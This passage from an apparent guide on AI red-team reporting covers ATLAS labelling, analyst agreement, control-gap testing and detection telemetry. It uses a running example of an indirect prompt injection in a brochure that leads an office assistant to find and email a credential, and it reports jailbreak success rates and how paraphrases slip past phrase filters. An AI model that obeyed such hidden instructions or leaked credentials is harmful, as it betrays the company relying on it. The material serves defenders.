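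Some of the links are also debatable. Promptfoo tests whether a model refuses requests about illegal drugs, and it maps that test to resource development, the tactic in which attackers prepare tools and infrastructure. A model that gives out drug recipes has a safety problem, but that is weak evidence of whether someone could prepare an attack on the company's AI system. A fixed table always gives the same test the same label, even when the label is poor.

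A platform from the security company Dreadnode keeps a fuller record of each finding. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that takes an operator's goal in ordinary language, then selects and runs the attacks. Each finding includes a severity, a score from 0 to 1, the prompt and response, the attack method, and a link to the full conversation. The platform also adds labels from ATLAS, OWASP, NIST and Google, based on the attack type and the category of the goal.

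In their case study, Dheekonda and colleagues tested Llama Scout, a Meta language model, with 68 harmful or discriminatory goals. The platform ran 674 attacks in about three hours and produced 573 findings. The results ranged from ransomware and a phishing email to a job advertisement with gendered language. The case study lists only two ATLAS labels for all of them, direct prompt injection and jailbreak. Because the definitions overlap, both labels could apply to almost any successful attack in the study, so they do little to distinguish one finding from another.

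Collapsing the attacks into two labels hides differences that would matter to anyone repairing the model. By the platform's own measure, role-play attacks and Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation, each succeeded 100% of the time. Attacks that disguised the request in base64, a text encoding, succeeded 75% of the time. A developer might respond to Crescendo by training the model on long conversations, and to the base64 attacks by decoding text before filtering it. An ATLAS chart would not show these separate results, although the underlying records keep them.

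A company that counts labelled findings as weaknesses may be counting some attacks that the model resisted. Dheekonda and colleagues report an attack success rate of about 85%, which matches 573 findings divided by 674 attacks. However, the platform classed only 401 attacks as full jailbreaks and 20 as partial ones, or 62% together, and the other 253 as refusals. The total of 421 full and partial jailbreaks equals the number of findings with medium severity or higher. The remaining 152 findings have low severity and are probably refusals that the automated judge still gave a score of at least 0.3.

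Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges make mistakes, such as scoring a partly compliant answer as a full jailbreak. Their platform lets people correct a finding's outcome and severity, then recalculates the totals. The corrections they describe don't include the technique label, which is also worth checking. Their list of ATLAS labels gives AML.T0049 as "Supply Chain Compromise", but in ATLAS that identifier refers to exploiting a public-facing application, and supply chain compromise is AML.T0010. The list also calls AML.T0053 "Exploit LLM Plugin/Tool", which is neither its current name nor its earlier one, LLM Plugin Compromise. Two analysts could produce different charts from the same findings if one searched by name and the other by identifier.

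### Measuring agreement beyond chance

The obvious way to test whether labels are reliable is to give two analysts the same findings and count how often they agree. But two people who both use one label most of the time will agree fairly often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *AiCEF* (2022), which describes a tool for writing cyber-security exercises, gives the usual formula:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

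Here p₀ is the share of findings on which the analysts agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each analyst uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Suppose two analysts, A and B, each label 100 findings as either prompt injection or jailbreak.

| | B: injection | B: jailbreak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
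| A: injection | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| A: jailbreak | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 55 + 25 = 80 findings, so p₀ is 0.80. By chance, both would choose injection with probability 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 and jailbreak with probability 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12, so pₑ is 0.54. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57. On a widely used scale from the statisticians Landis and Koch, values between 0.41 and 0.60 are "moderate" and those between 0.61 and 0.80 are "substantial". In the company's reports, A's chart would show 30 jailbreaks and B's would show 40.

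When a label is rare, kappa can be close to zero even though analysts agree on almost every finding. Suppose two analysts review the same 100 findings and each applies "triggered injection" once, but to different findings. They agree on 98% of the findings, yet kappa is slightly below zero because they never apply the label to the same one. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020), two annotators labelled the kinds of reasoning needed to understand pairs of sentences. For one rare label, they agreed 98.99% of the time, but kappa was nearly zero.

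Many ATLAS techniques will be rare in any one company's findings, so high average agreement can come mostly from a few common labels. A company should therefore look at agreement for each technique and keep the raw counts alongside kappa. For the rarest techniques, having a second analyst check every finding may be more practical.

### How often people agree on ATT&CK labels

The closest evidence comes from research on labeling written reports of conventional attacks with ATT&CK techniques. When annotators judge a given passage or label, they usually reach substantial agreement. For *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two researchers checked whether existing labels on 147 attack descriptions were correct. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near agreement, was 0.67. Checking a proposed label is probably easier than choosing one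 from the whole list, so this figure may overstate how well analysts would agree if they chose the labels themselves.

*Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026) used a harder task. Two annotators labelled sentences from the summaries of 83 incident reports, choosing from 211 techniques. Kappa averaged 0.68 across 114 techniques, and 49 of them (43%) fell below the study's quality threshold of 0.7. The annotators left out sub-techniques, so the study didn't test distinctions as fine as the one between direct and indirect prompt injection.

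Training and written rules may help analysts choose the same label. *CTI2TTP* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.76 on its own dataset and 0.74 on a set of contested cases from another dataset. The researchers examined the patterns of disagreement, then addressed the difficult cases in their guidelines and in the examples they used to train annotators. The study doesn't isolate the effect of this guidance, but a red team could easily develop similar guidance from its own disputed findings.

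Agreement looks worse when annotators must also decide which passages describe a technique. *CTI-HAL* (2025) measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, and found an average of 0.70 for reports about one hacking group. For one of these reports, one annotator made 22 annotations and another made 19. They had 11 annotations in common and agreed on eight of those. The two annotators therefore fully agreed on only eight of the 30 distinct annotations, even though the average alpha for that report was 0.65, which counts as substantial agreement.

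*AnnoCTR* (2024) compared the sets of techniques that two annotators found in each of nine documents. The average F1 score, which measures the overlap between two sets, was 54%. At that score, two annotators who each listed ten techniques for a document would share about five. The second annotator had trained on a similar task in a different field, so two ATT&CK specialists might agree more often. But a company could easily have a similar mix of expertise if a security analyst labels some findings and a machine-learning engineer labels the rest.

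None of these studies tested AI red-team findings or ATLAS labels, and agreement on those could be higher or lower. Red-teamers know what they tried and have the logs, whereas the annotators had to infer the attack from someone else's summary. But ATLAS has overlapping entries for AI agents, as the office assistant's search step shows, and analysts have had less time to settle on conventions for them.

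A company can measure how often its analysts agree without much work. Two analysts separately label the same sample of findings, each deciding how to split them into steps, and compare results before discussing them. They should keep the original labels, because agreement will look higher after discussion. The company can then turn each disagreement into a written rule, such as when to use "triggered" instead of "indirect".

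### How well models label attacks

Language models could take over some of this work, but their accuracy depends on the task. *SoK: Honeypots & LLMs* (2025) reviews research on honeypots, decoy systems that record what attackers do. In that research, a language model trained for the task assigned ATT&CK tactics to commands with more than 90% accuracy. GPT-4o reached 87% when choosing among five labels for web requests, and GPT-4 reached 72.46% when labelling logs with ATT&CK techniques. These results come from different datasets, so they aren't directly comparable, but it would make sense for accuracy to fall as the number of possible labels grows.

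The review also describes a study of rules for Snort, a tool that detects network intrusions. In that study, older machine-learning methods consistently labelled the rules more accurately than language models did, though the language models could explain their choices. GPT-4 and GPT-4o date from 2023 and 2024, and current models may do considerably better.

A technique name paired with the wrong identifier is easy to catch. In *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK*, language models sometimes made this error when labelling records of low-level activity on a computer. The researchers responded by putting the official list of names and identifiers in the prompt. In another version, they retrieved relevant ATT&CK passages so that the model could compare the observed behaviour with fewer candidates. A company can also check every pair against MITRE's data file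 with a short script. This would have caught the mismatched names in Dreadnode's list, but it can't catch a valid label on the wrong finding.

Labels from a language model can also be poor training data for other tools. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026), from a project involving Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, trained a classifier to link known software vulnerabilities to techniques. The researchers added 984 examples labelled by a language model to an expert-curated set and reported that this did not improve the classifier. They released the version trained only on expert labels, and published the version trained on both sets "not for use" but so that others could reproduce the comparison.

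These studies are also about conventional attacks, so they don't show how accurately a model would label AI red-team findings. For now, a model can reasonably suggest labels, each supported by a quotation from the record, for an analyst to confirm. The analyst should label a sample without seeing the suggestions, since people may accept a plausible label they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

### When the taxonomy changes

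Even a label that everyone agreed on can become outdated, which affects any coverage chart that uses it. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth, which covers attempts to avoid detection, and Defense Impairment, which covers attempts to disable or break defences. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for users of its security-monitoring software, explains that Stealth kept the old tactic's identifier, TA0005, while Defense Impairment got a new one, TA0112. A few techniques moved to other tactics.

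Suppose a company has written ten custom detection rules under Defense Evasion. Six look for attackers who hide their activity, and four look for attackers who switch off security tools. After the update, the ten rules still run and raise the same alerts. But Elastic's coverage grid leaves out custom rules with retired labels, so all ten disappear from it until someone relabels them. The grid then shows six rules under Stealth and four under Defense Impairment. A separate chart that tracks TA0005 over time would drop from ten rules to six, which a manager could easily mistake for a loss of detection.

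Relabelling requires some judgement. Elastic updates the labels on its own prebuilt rules, but its customers must decide whether each custom rule concerns hiding from defences or disabling them. MITRE also changed some techniques' identifiers. For example, it merged Impair Defenses (T1562) and two of its sub-techniques into a new technique, Disable or Modify Tools (T1685). A rule labelled only T1562 therefore needs a new label even if its code hasn't changed.

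Old alerts are also a problem because each one keeps the label it had when it was created. According to Elastic, a search for TA0005 can therefore return both older Defense Evasion alerts and newer Stealth alerts. An investigator who wants everything that once counted as Defense Evasion has to search for both TA0005 and TA0112 and check for techniques that moved elsewhere.

ATT&CK also grows between releases, though more slowly than ATLAS. Its enterprise list grew from 222 techniques in April to 227 in October, enough to lower a coverage percentage slightly.

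ATLAS labels need the same care. AI Agent Tool Invocation kept its identifier, AML.T0053, when MITRE renamed it, so a search by identifier would still find old records. ATT&CK's TA0005 also kept its identifier, but its meaning narrowed. Recording the name, identifier and version together avoids confusion from either change. MITRE's *Version History* links to earlier editions of ATT&CK, where an analyst can look up what an old label meant.

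When a new release of ATLAS appears, the analyst should keep the old label and add the new one beside it. To compare the office assistant's March and September tests, the company should label both using the same version. That may mean going back to the March records to relabel the findings, which is possible only if the company kept the brochure, the logs and the description of what the assistant did.

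## How do labelled findings show which controls are missing?

The test of the office assistant produced three ATLAS labels: indirect prompt injection, misuse of the agent's tools, and exfiltration (sending data out) through those tools. To identify missing controls, the analyst still has to look up which controls could stop each technique, find out which of them the company has, and check how those performed in the test.

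### From a technique to a test result

The assistant's search for the credential is labelled AI Agent Tool Invocation. One mitigation ATLAS lists for that technique is guidelines, which are instructions that steer the model towards some outputs and away from others. PromptRiskDB's one-line explanation for the link is that guidelines can instruct the model to refuse unsafe inputs.

At this point the mitigation is only a candidate. The installed control might be a paragraph in the office assistant's standing instructions that forbids it to send credentials to anyone. The test result is what the assistant did when the red team tried to make it send them. The mitigation can fail at any stage. Guidelines may be a poor defence for this product, the company may never have written any, an engineer may have left them out of the version that employees use, or the model may not follow them.

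Teams can test how well controls work against attacks before release. Wilson (2025) argues in *Automating Generative AI Guidelines* that engineers can use automated tests during development to see how well a system's guidelines work against prompt injection. The attack scripts that MITRE has begun writing could serve the same purpose. MITRE (2026) designed them so testers can swap in a different model, and plans to connect them to Caldera, its tool for automating attack exercises. A company could then repeat the same attack whenever its supplier changes the model.

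### Four kinds of control gap

A control can fail to protect a company because it is absent, misconfigured or ineffective. It can also be untested, in which case nobody knows whether it works. Suppose the company reviews four controls that could have stopped the brochure attack:

- An input filter scans text for hidden instructions before the model reads it.
- Separation of untrusted content marks text from outside documents and tells the model to treat it as information only.
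- Tool permissions limit which files the assistant can open.
- An approval step makes the employee confirm any message to an outside address.

The table gives an invented result for each.

| Control | State | Evidence from the test | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Misconfigured | It was running but read only what employees typed, so it never saw the brochure | Make it read attachments and retest |
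| Separation of untrusted content | Ineffective against this attack | The brochure's text was marked, yet the assistant followed the instruction in 14 of 20 attempts | Strengthen or replace it |
| Tool permissions | Never tested | The assistant may not open personnel files, but the testers planted the credential elsewhere | Plant one in the personnel files and retest |
| Approval before sending | Absent | The assistant sent all nine messages without asking | Build it |

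The filter and the separation failed in the same 14 attempts, so the finding alone doesn't show whether a control was misconfigured or ineffective. The filter's log has no entry for the brochure, which means the filter was misconfigured and never checked it. Buying a better filter would waste money if it too read only typed messages, because it would also miss the brochure. If the log had shown that the filter read the brochure and rated it safe, the company would have a reason to look for another product.

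The label "ineffective" applies only to particular attacks. The separation might still stop a clumsier instruction. It may even have helped in the six attempts in which the assistant ignored the brochure, but the assistant might have ignored the instruction anyway. To find out, the testers would have to repeat the attack with the separation switched off.

People often mistake untested controls for working ones. The permission on personnel files may be sound, but colouring it green in the grid because it exists would only record an assumption. Later controls can also go untested when an earlier one stops the attack. If the filter had removed the hidden instruction, the assistant would never have searched for a credential, and the test would not have shown whether permissions or approval worked. To test those controls, testers may need to switch the filter off in a test copy of the system.

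### Tables that link attacks to controls

The company needs a list of candidate controls, especially ones nobody thought to install. ATLAS is the obvious place to start because the findings already have its labels. PromptRiskDB's *Deployment AI Mitigations* groups 24 ATLAS mitigations under the deployment stage, including one on configuring permissions for agents' tools. That mitigation suits the office assistant, but the company still has to decide which folders the assistant may search and who may receive its messages.

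US federal agencies generally choose their controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, which covers information systems of all kinds. *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE report (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), links the catalogue's controls to attacks on AI systems. Its main table has a row for each threat, with a related ATLAS identifier. The table divides an AI system into its environment (such as networks and storage), platform, models and data, and lists the relevant controls for each part. The report identifies 100 controls that AI may affect and supplies questions for assessors to ask about them.

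An analyst could have trouble finding the brochure attack in this table, because a search for any of the office assistant's three labels would miss both relevant rows. Prompt attacks appear in the row for insecure deserialization, which is usually a flaw in which a program unpacks data and runs malicious code hidden inside. That row's ATLAS identifier is AML.T0050, for command and scripting interpreters, and its suggested controls are input validation (SI-10) and protection against denial of service (SC-05). The row for disclosure of sensitive information is more useful. It describes prompts that make a system leak data from connected sources, and its controls include least privilege (AC-06), which means giving each user or program only the access it needs. But its ATLAS identifier is AML.T0048, for external harms.

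SAFE-AI also uses a version of the ATLAS matrix from before MITRE added exfiltration through an agent's tools, so it has no label for the attack's last step.

The most useful column may be the one for residual risk, the risk that remains after a company applies the controls. For prompt attacks, Kressel and colleagues warn that an attacker may exploit unknown flaws in a neural network's logic even when the company has checked the input carefully. A company could therefore install input validation as recommended and still fail the brochure test. They also note that a company using an outside AI service usually shares responsibility for a control with the provider. The office assistant's supplier might build an approval feature but leave customers to switch it on, and the company could easily assume it was already working.

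NIST is preparing its own links between AI attacks and SP 800-53 in the form of overlays, which are selections of controls adapted to particular situations. In an outline of the first overlay, NIST (2026) describes how it maps attacks from its own taxonomy to controls, identifies the controls that organisations should already have, and adapts the selection to each use. The sample entry for least privilege applies to models and automated pipelines as well as human users. Each entry also has a place for an attack identifier, such as NIST AML.011. Analysts could confuse this identifier with AML.T0011, the ATLAS technique called User Execution.

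The outline assumes that an organisation has already implemented NIST's standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems. A company that hasn't could follow the overlay closely and still lack basic protections. NIST has asked for comments on this assumption.

The first overlay won't help much with the office assistant because it covers predictive AI, with examples about forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants. The volumes on generative AI and agents come later. NIST planned to release the first public drafts by mid-2026, but its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated that October, has only a concept paper and the January outline. The overlays will be voluntary, and NIST says that organisations may use as many or as few of the suggestions as apply to them.

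The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, publishes a spreadsheet of controls for cloud-based AI systems. Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026) counts 247 control objectives in 18 domains, including one against prompt injection (AIS-15). According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025), which describes the previous version, the spreadsheet classifies each objective by threat category, who is responsible for it and other attributes. The possible owners range from the model's developer to the customer, so these classifications could help the company and its supplier settle who should switch on the approval step.

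The matrix links its controls to attacks only loosely. According to ReversingLabs, a software security vendor, the matrix uses nine threat categories, whereas ATLAS had 101 techniques in May 2026. Many techniques must therefore share a category, and a control linked to that category may address only a few of them.

In this catalogue, "gap" can also mean that another framework has no equivalent control. Bregkou compares the matrix with other frameworks and reports a "full gap" for 45% of the matrix's controls against NIST's AI risk documents. Bregkou says the omission is intentional because NIST leaves infrastructure security to other publications, so a company that follows the NIST documents may still have all of these controls in place. The matrix also comes with 320 questions for assessing a company's own controls or a supplier's, but a "yes" in a self-assessment still needs to be tested.

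A link in any of these tables is evidence that the table's compilers considered a control relevant to an attack, which is enough to produce a list of possible controls. It isn't evidence that a particular company installed the control, set it up correctly or stopped any attacks with it.

### Starting from the asset

The AI Defense Matrix instead starts from what a company needs to protect. Zeltser created the grid with Sounil Yu and describes it in *Making Sense of Security for AI*. The rows are eight kinds of AI asset, including models, training data and AI-generated code. The columns are the six functions in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For each of the 48 cells, users check whether they have any process or technology that belongs there, and they list the empty cells as gaps.

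In this grid, the text of the brochure is runtime AI data, the assistant's tool calls are AI traffic, and its permissions fall under AI agent identities. In the last row, the company might notice under "respond" that it has no quick way to suspend the assistant's access during an attack. The red-team finding wouldn't have shown this problem, because the test ended when the credential left the company.

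However, a single product can fill a cell even if it doesn't work properly. The misconfigured input filter would count as protection for runtime AI data even though it never reads attachments. The grid is therefore better for finding missing controls than broken ones. It also leaves out the attacker's route, so someone using only the grid wouldn't see that a brochure, a file search and an outgoing message were parts of one attack.

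### A rate limit that seemed to stop jailbreaks

Even a test result can give credit to the wrong control. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, a preprint from June, compared four imitation chatbots. They were stubs, small programs that return scripted replies without using a language model, and they had different defences:

- The first had none.
- The second had a phrase filter, which refused any request matching one of eight patterns from well-known attacks.
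- The third had usage limits: a cap on the length of replies, a single permitted model, and a maximum of five requests per second from one address.
- The fourth had the phrase filter and the usage limits. It also required a login to see the chatbot's tools and removed credentials and personal data from prompts and replies.

Maiorano attacked each stub with the same 17 probes, or test attacks, from five categories in OWASP's list for LLM applications. A scanner tried each probe at several addresses on the target, so one probe could produce more than one finding. The table shows the number of findings.

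| Category | Probes | No defences | Phrase filter | Usage limits | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak (LLM01) | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure (LLM02) | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency (LLM06) | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System prompt leakage (LLM07) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption (LLM10) | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

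Ten runs against each stub gave the same counts. Since the replies were scripted, the repetition shows that the measurement was stable but adds little evidence about real chatbots.

The totals don't describe one chatbot becoming safer as it gains defences, because the stub with usage limits did not have the phrase filter. That stub produced no jailbreak findings, even though nothing in it examined what a prompt said. Maiorano had recorded in advance which categories should produce findings on each stub, and 17 of the 20 predictions were correct. The three wrong predictions were that usage limits would not affect jailbreaks, information disclosure or system prompt leakage.

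The scanner sent all its probes one after another from a single address, and some probes involved several requests, including a deliberate burst of ten. Once it exceeded five requests in a second, the rate limit rejected further requests regardless of content. Some jailbreak prompts were among the rejected requests, so the scanner got no answer to them and recorded no finding. An attacker who waited a moment before sending the same prompt would have got through.

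A company that filled in its grid from these results would mark jailbreaks as controlled, even though none of its controls recognises a jailbreak. Maiorano also points out that if the company later relaxed the limit for heavy users, it could bring back an information leak it never knew it had.

The same problem affects the stub with the full set of defences. Its usage limits had already removed all findings in four of the five categories on their own, so the zeros in those categories don't show whether the credential filter worked. Only the fifth category, excessive agency, improved further. The login requirement is the likely cause, but this stub added two controls at once, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate its effect.

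A single total would have hidden most of this. The scanner also checked for conventional web attacks, and with those checks included, the total fell from 78 findings on the undefended stub to 37 on the fully defended one. None of the 37 came from the probes in the table, and most were false alarms in which the scanner counted a refusal message as a successful attack.

Maiorano also calculated a score for blocking visible at the edge of the network, based on how many requests received an error code. The undefended stub and the phrase filter each scored 0, and the other two each scored 9. The phrase filter sent its refusals as ordinary successful responses, so monitoring equipment that reads only response codes would show the same result for it as for no defence. This score does not measure alerts.

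### The same filter against other prompts

The phrase filter also worked less well than its first result suggested. In a larger test, Maiorano used 60 attack prompts and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, write five paraphrases of each. The filter, which had left no jailbreak findings in the first test, blocked only 4 of the 20 new jailbreak prompts and 5 of their 100 paraphrases. It blocked 2 of the 8 prompts that tried to extract the system prompt and none of their 40 paraphrases.

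Most of the decline came before any paraphrasing. The filter's patterns matched the six jailbreaks in the first test, but most of the 20 new ones used other wording. The first result therefore mainly measured the overlap between the filter's patterns and the jailbreaks chosen to test it. A company can repeat this mistake by testing a filter with the public examples its supplier used to write it.

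Maiorano paused for 0.3 seconds between requests in this test so that the rate limit wouldn't interfere. In an earlier version without the pause, the stubs with usage limits appeared to block at least 98% of prompts. With the pause, the usage limits alone blocked nothing, and the full set blocked the same number of prompts as the phrase filter. Maiorano concludes that usage limits resist paraphrasing. That is plausible, since a rate limit ignores wording, but this test is poor evidence for it because the usage limits blocked nothing before or after paraphrasing.

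The block rates are low, but some of the attacks that weren't blocked may still have failed. The credential filter edits a reply instead of refusing the request, so this test didn't count its edits as blocks. The login requirement protects the list of tools, which the test didn't try to reach.

A fifth target was Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the full set of defences. It had the same block rates as the phrase filter, which suggests that the model's safety training added nothing. Maiorano is cautious about this result because there was no comparison without the filter. The scoring may also have missed refusals in Gemini's own words, because an answer counted as a refusal only if it contained the filter's stock phrase or came with certain error codes.

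The percentages are uncertain. With 4 of 20 prompts blocked, the 95% confidence interval runs from 8% to 42%. Maiorano reports a p-value of 0.04 for the difference between the original jailbreaks and their paraphrases, but the calculation treats all 100 paraphrases as independent, when they are five variants of each of the same 20 prompts. Variants of one prompt may well succeed or fail together, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value suggests. Maiorano also checked only 15 of the 300 paraphrases by hand to see whether they were still attacks. If some had become harmless, the filter was right to let them through.

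All the paraphrases came from one model, and other methods might produce a smaller or larger drop. Maiorano expects that a determined attacker could do more damage. The explanation for the rate limit is based on the order and speed of the requests, not on these percentages.

### Testing one control at a time

The study suggests that a company should credit a control only after changing that control alone and repeating the same tests. The office assistant's company could do this in a test copy of its system, with planted credentials. The table shows invented results for 20 attempts with each set-up. In March, the company had the misconfigured filter, the separation of untrusted content and the permission on personnel files, but no approval step.

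| Set-up | Followed the instruction | Found the credential | Sent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in March | 14 | 11 | 9 |
| March, with separation switched off | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| March, with the filter reading attachments | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| March, with permissions that exclude files containing credentials | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| March, with approval before sending | 14 | 11 | 1 |
| All three improvements | 6 | 0 | 0 |
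| All three improvements, then approval removed | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Switching off the separation made almost no difference, so it probably wasn't the reason the six attempts failed in March. Twenty attempts are too few to rule out a small benefit.

The repaired filter seems to help, and the evidence is clearest at the step where it acts. If the repair had no effect, a difference at that step as large as 14 against 6 would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and a difference in credentials sent as large as 9 against 4 would occur about 18% of the time. If the testers recorded only whether the credential left the company, they would need many more attempts to show the benefit.

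The stricter permissions stopped the theft, but the assistant still followed the hidden instruction 14 times. The company can record a control for the credential search but should leave indirect prompt injection marked as a gap, because an attacker could hide a different instruction that the permissions allow the assistant to carry out, such as forwarding a customer's address.

Approval also worked well by itself, failing only once, when an employee confirmed a message without reading it. But removing it from the improved system changed nothing, because the permissions had already hidden the credential. A company that tested only by removal might conclude that approval was useless and drop it, then lose a confidential file that the assistant is allowed to open. Each control is therefore worth testing both by adding it to a weak system and by removing it from a strong one.

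These comparisons are fair only if everything else stays the same, including the model version, the prompts and the number of attempts. The testers should start a new session for each attempt and space out requests to avoid rate limits, unless they are testing those limits. They should use several brochures with different wording, including some that the filter's developers haven't seen. They should also send ordinary brochures, because a filter that rejects every attachment would pass the attack test but make the assistant useless.

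Controls can also affect each other in ways that these tests miss. As Maiorano notes, measuring every interaction requires testing all combinations, and the number doubles with each new control, so four controls need 16 set-ups and ten need 1,024. Testing each control alone and then removing each from the full set takes 10 set-ups for four controls and 22 for ten, including one with no controls and one with all of them. A company can test all combinations only for controls that act on the same step, such as the filter and the separation of untrusted content.

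## How do labelled findings show which attacks go undetected?

In nine of the 20 attempts in March, the office assistant emailed a planted credential to an outside address. If nobody on the company's security operations team reacted to any of the nine messages, the analyst can mark the injection, the file search and the theft as undetected. To fix the gap, the company also needs to know why nobody reacted. The assistant may have kept no record, or someone on the team may have seen an alert and closed it.

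### From the event to a response

Defenders notice an attack only if five things happen in order:

1. The system records the event, with the details that a rule needs.
2. The record reaches the security operations team.
3. A rule matches the record.
4. The match raises an alert that analysts can see.
5. Someone recognises the attack in time to act.

In *You Can't Detect What You Can't See*, Mitropoulos gives two examples of broken links from his work in conventional security. A client complained that his team had missed some activity, but the client had never forwarded the logs from the affected systems. A colleague spent hours searching a web proxy's logs for file hashes, which are short codes that identify files, but web proxy logs don't contain them. An automated rule with the same mistake would run without errors and never match anything.

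The fourth link can break when a rule only writes its matches to a log, or when a display filter hides the alert. The fifth depends partly on speed. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Telemetry Confidence Scoring* recommends triggering a test event and measuring how long its record takes to arrive, on a scale from days to almost no delay. Even if the office assistant has already sent the email, a fast alert would let the company cancel the credential before the attacker uses it.

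### Replaying a finding with the defenders

The red team can find where detection failed by repeating the attack and tracing each attempt through the company's systems with the security operations team. In this invented example, the red team sends brochures until the assistant has emailed the planted credential ten times.

| Link | Thefts that got this far | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant recorded the search and the message | 10 | |
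| Records reached the security team | 6 | Nobody had connected one office's server |
| A rule matched | 4 | The rule looks for "password", but the assistant twice searched for "access key" |
| An alert appeared | 4 | |
| An analyst recognised the attack within an hour | 1 | Analysts took the other three for employees' own searches |

The company could report a detection rate of 40% or 10% from this test, depending on whether it counts alerts or recognised attacks. The table also helps it choose what to repair. Four records never reached the rule because their server wasn't connected. When the teams load these records by hand, the rule matches three, so connecting the server would have produced seven alerts instead of four. Adding "access key" to the rule without connecting the server would have produced six. Neither repair would help the analysts who closed three alerts, because the alert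 doesn't show them what the employee had asked the assistant to do.

As in most red-team tests, the analysts on duty shouldn't know when the replay will happen. The two teams can compare notes afterwards. The company can also run a new rule over the stored records from March, which takes less work but tests only the third link.

The planted credential can distort the result too. A rule that matches that exact string will catch every replay but miss the theft of a real password. The rule is still useful because employees have no reason to use a planted credential, but the company should count it separately.

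### What an AI system needs to record

Investigators of the brochure attack need telemetry on prompts and replies, the content the assistant retrieved, its tool calls, the identities involved, and the decisions of its guardrails. Conventional monitoring captures some of this, such as logins and outgoing email, but the rest has to come from the AI application.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common names and formats for telemetry so that different products can read each other's records. Its conventions for generative AI cover much of what the company needs, but applications leave out the most revealing fields unless someone switches them on. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes these fields, which hold the text of prompts, replies and tool arguments, optional. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the available fields, including those for retrieved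 documents and the agent's identity.

| Telemetry | What it shows about the brochure attack | OpenTelemetry's conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | The employee asked only for a summary | Off by default |
| Retrieved content | The brochure contained an instruction | At least an identifier and relevance score for each document; text not required |
| Tool calls | What the assistant searched for and whom it wrote to | Tool name recommended; arguments and results off by default |
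| Identities | Which agent acted, in which conversation | Fields for both, but none for the employee |
| Guardrail decisions | Whether the filter read the brochure, and its verdict | No field in the list |

With the default settings, the company could learn that the assistant had used its search and messaging tools, but not what it searched for or where it sent the result. A document's identifier is also weak evidence if someone can change the document later. For example, an attacker could remove the hidden instruction from a web page after the assistant has read it.

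Because the list has no field for guardrail decisions, suppliers record them in their own ways. A Microsoft software library logs what a guardrail examined, whether it allowed or denied it, the reason, and the category and severity of any risk. Developers can leave the text itself out of the log. NVIDIA's guardrail software uses different record types and reconstructs the records after a request has finished, so a rule that waits for them can't interrupt that request.

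*0033 Observability*, a proposal from the Kubernetes community's Kube Agentic Networking project, would record a check's decision separately from whether the check succeeded. This would help defenders distinguish a filter that judged a brochure safe from one that crashed and let it through. The proposal would also mark decisions that came from built-in fallback behaviour instead of a rule someone wrote, which could keep a company from crediting the wrong control.

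OpenTelemetry has moved the conventions to a separate repository, where they were still in development and had no official release on 21 August 2026, according to TrueFoundry (2026), a company that sells AI infrastructure. To avoid breaking existing set-ups, OpenTelemetry tells developers to keep producing the older format by default and offer the new one as an option. Two applications in the same company may therefore use different names for the same field. For example, the field for a model's provider used to be "gen_ai.system" and is now "gen_ai.provider.name". A rule that reads only the old name would miss records from applications that use the new one, without raising an error.

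### The cost and privacy of keeping prompts

OpenTelemetry gives three reasons for leaving prompt text out by default: the cost of storage, legal requirements, and the need to give some people access to operational records and others access to users' data. Employees may paste a medical certificate or a draft dismissal letter into an office assistant. If the company copies every prompt into its general logs, engineers who only need to know why the assistant is slow could read these documents.

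OpenTelemetry describes three options for handling conversation text. An application can record no text, which is the default. It can put the text in its ordinary telemetry, which suits test systems where volume is low and privacy rules don't apply. Or it can store the text elsewhere and put only a reference in the telemetry, which OpenTelemetry recommends for live systems that handle sensitive or large amounts of data. With separate storage, the company could let the security team open a conversation only when investigating an alert.

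Because of these options, a rule may catch the brochure every time testers replay it in a test copy that records everything, but miss it in the version employees use, which may record no text for the rule to read. The company therefore needs to repeat at least part of the replay on the live system, or check that both have the same logging settings.

Measures that save money can also remove evidence. OpenTelemetry allows applications to shorten long messages, which could cut off an instruction at the end of a brochure. Many companies keep only a sample of their telemetry. If the company kept a random 10% of conversations, it would expect to have recorded about one of the nine thefts in March.

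A company could instead run its rule inside the application, while the text is still in memory, and keep only the result. It might record that a search was about credentials and that a message went to an unfamiliar address. This would expose less private information, but investigators couldn't read the original conversation or test a better rule on it later.

### What looks like the attack but isn't

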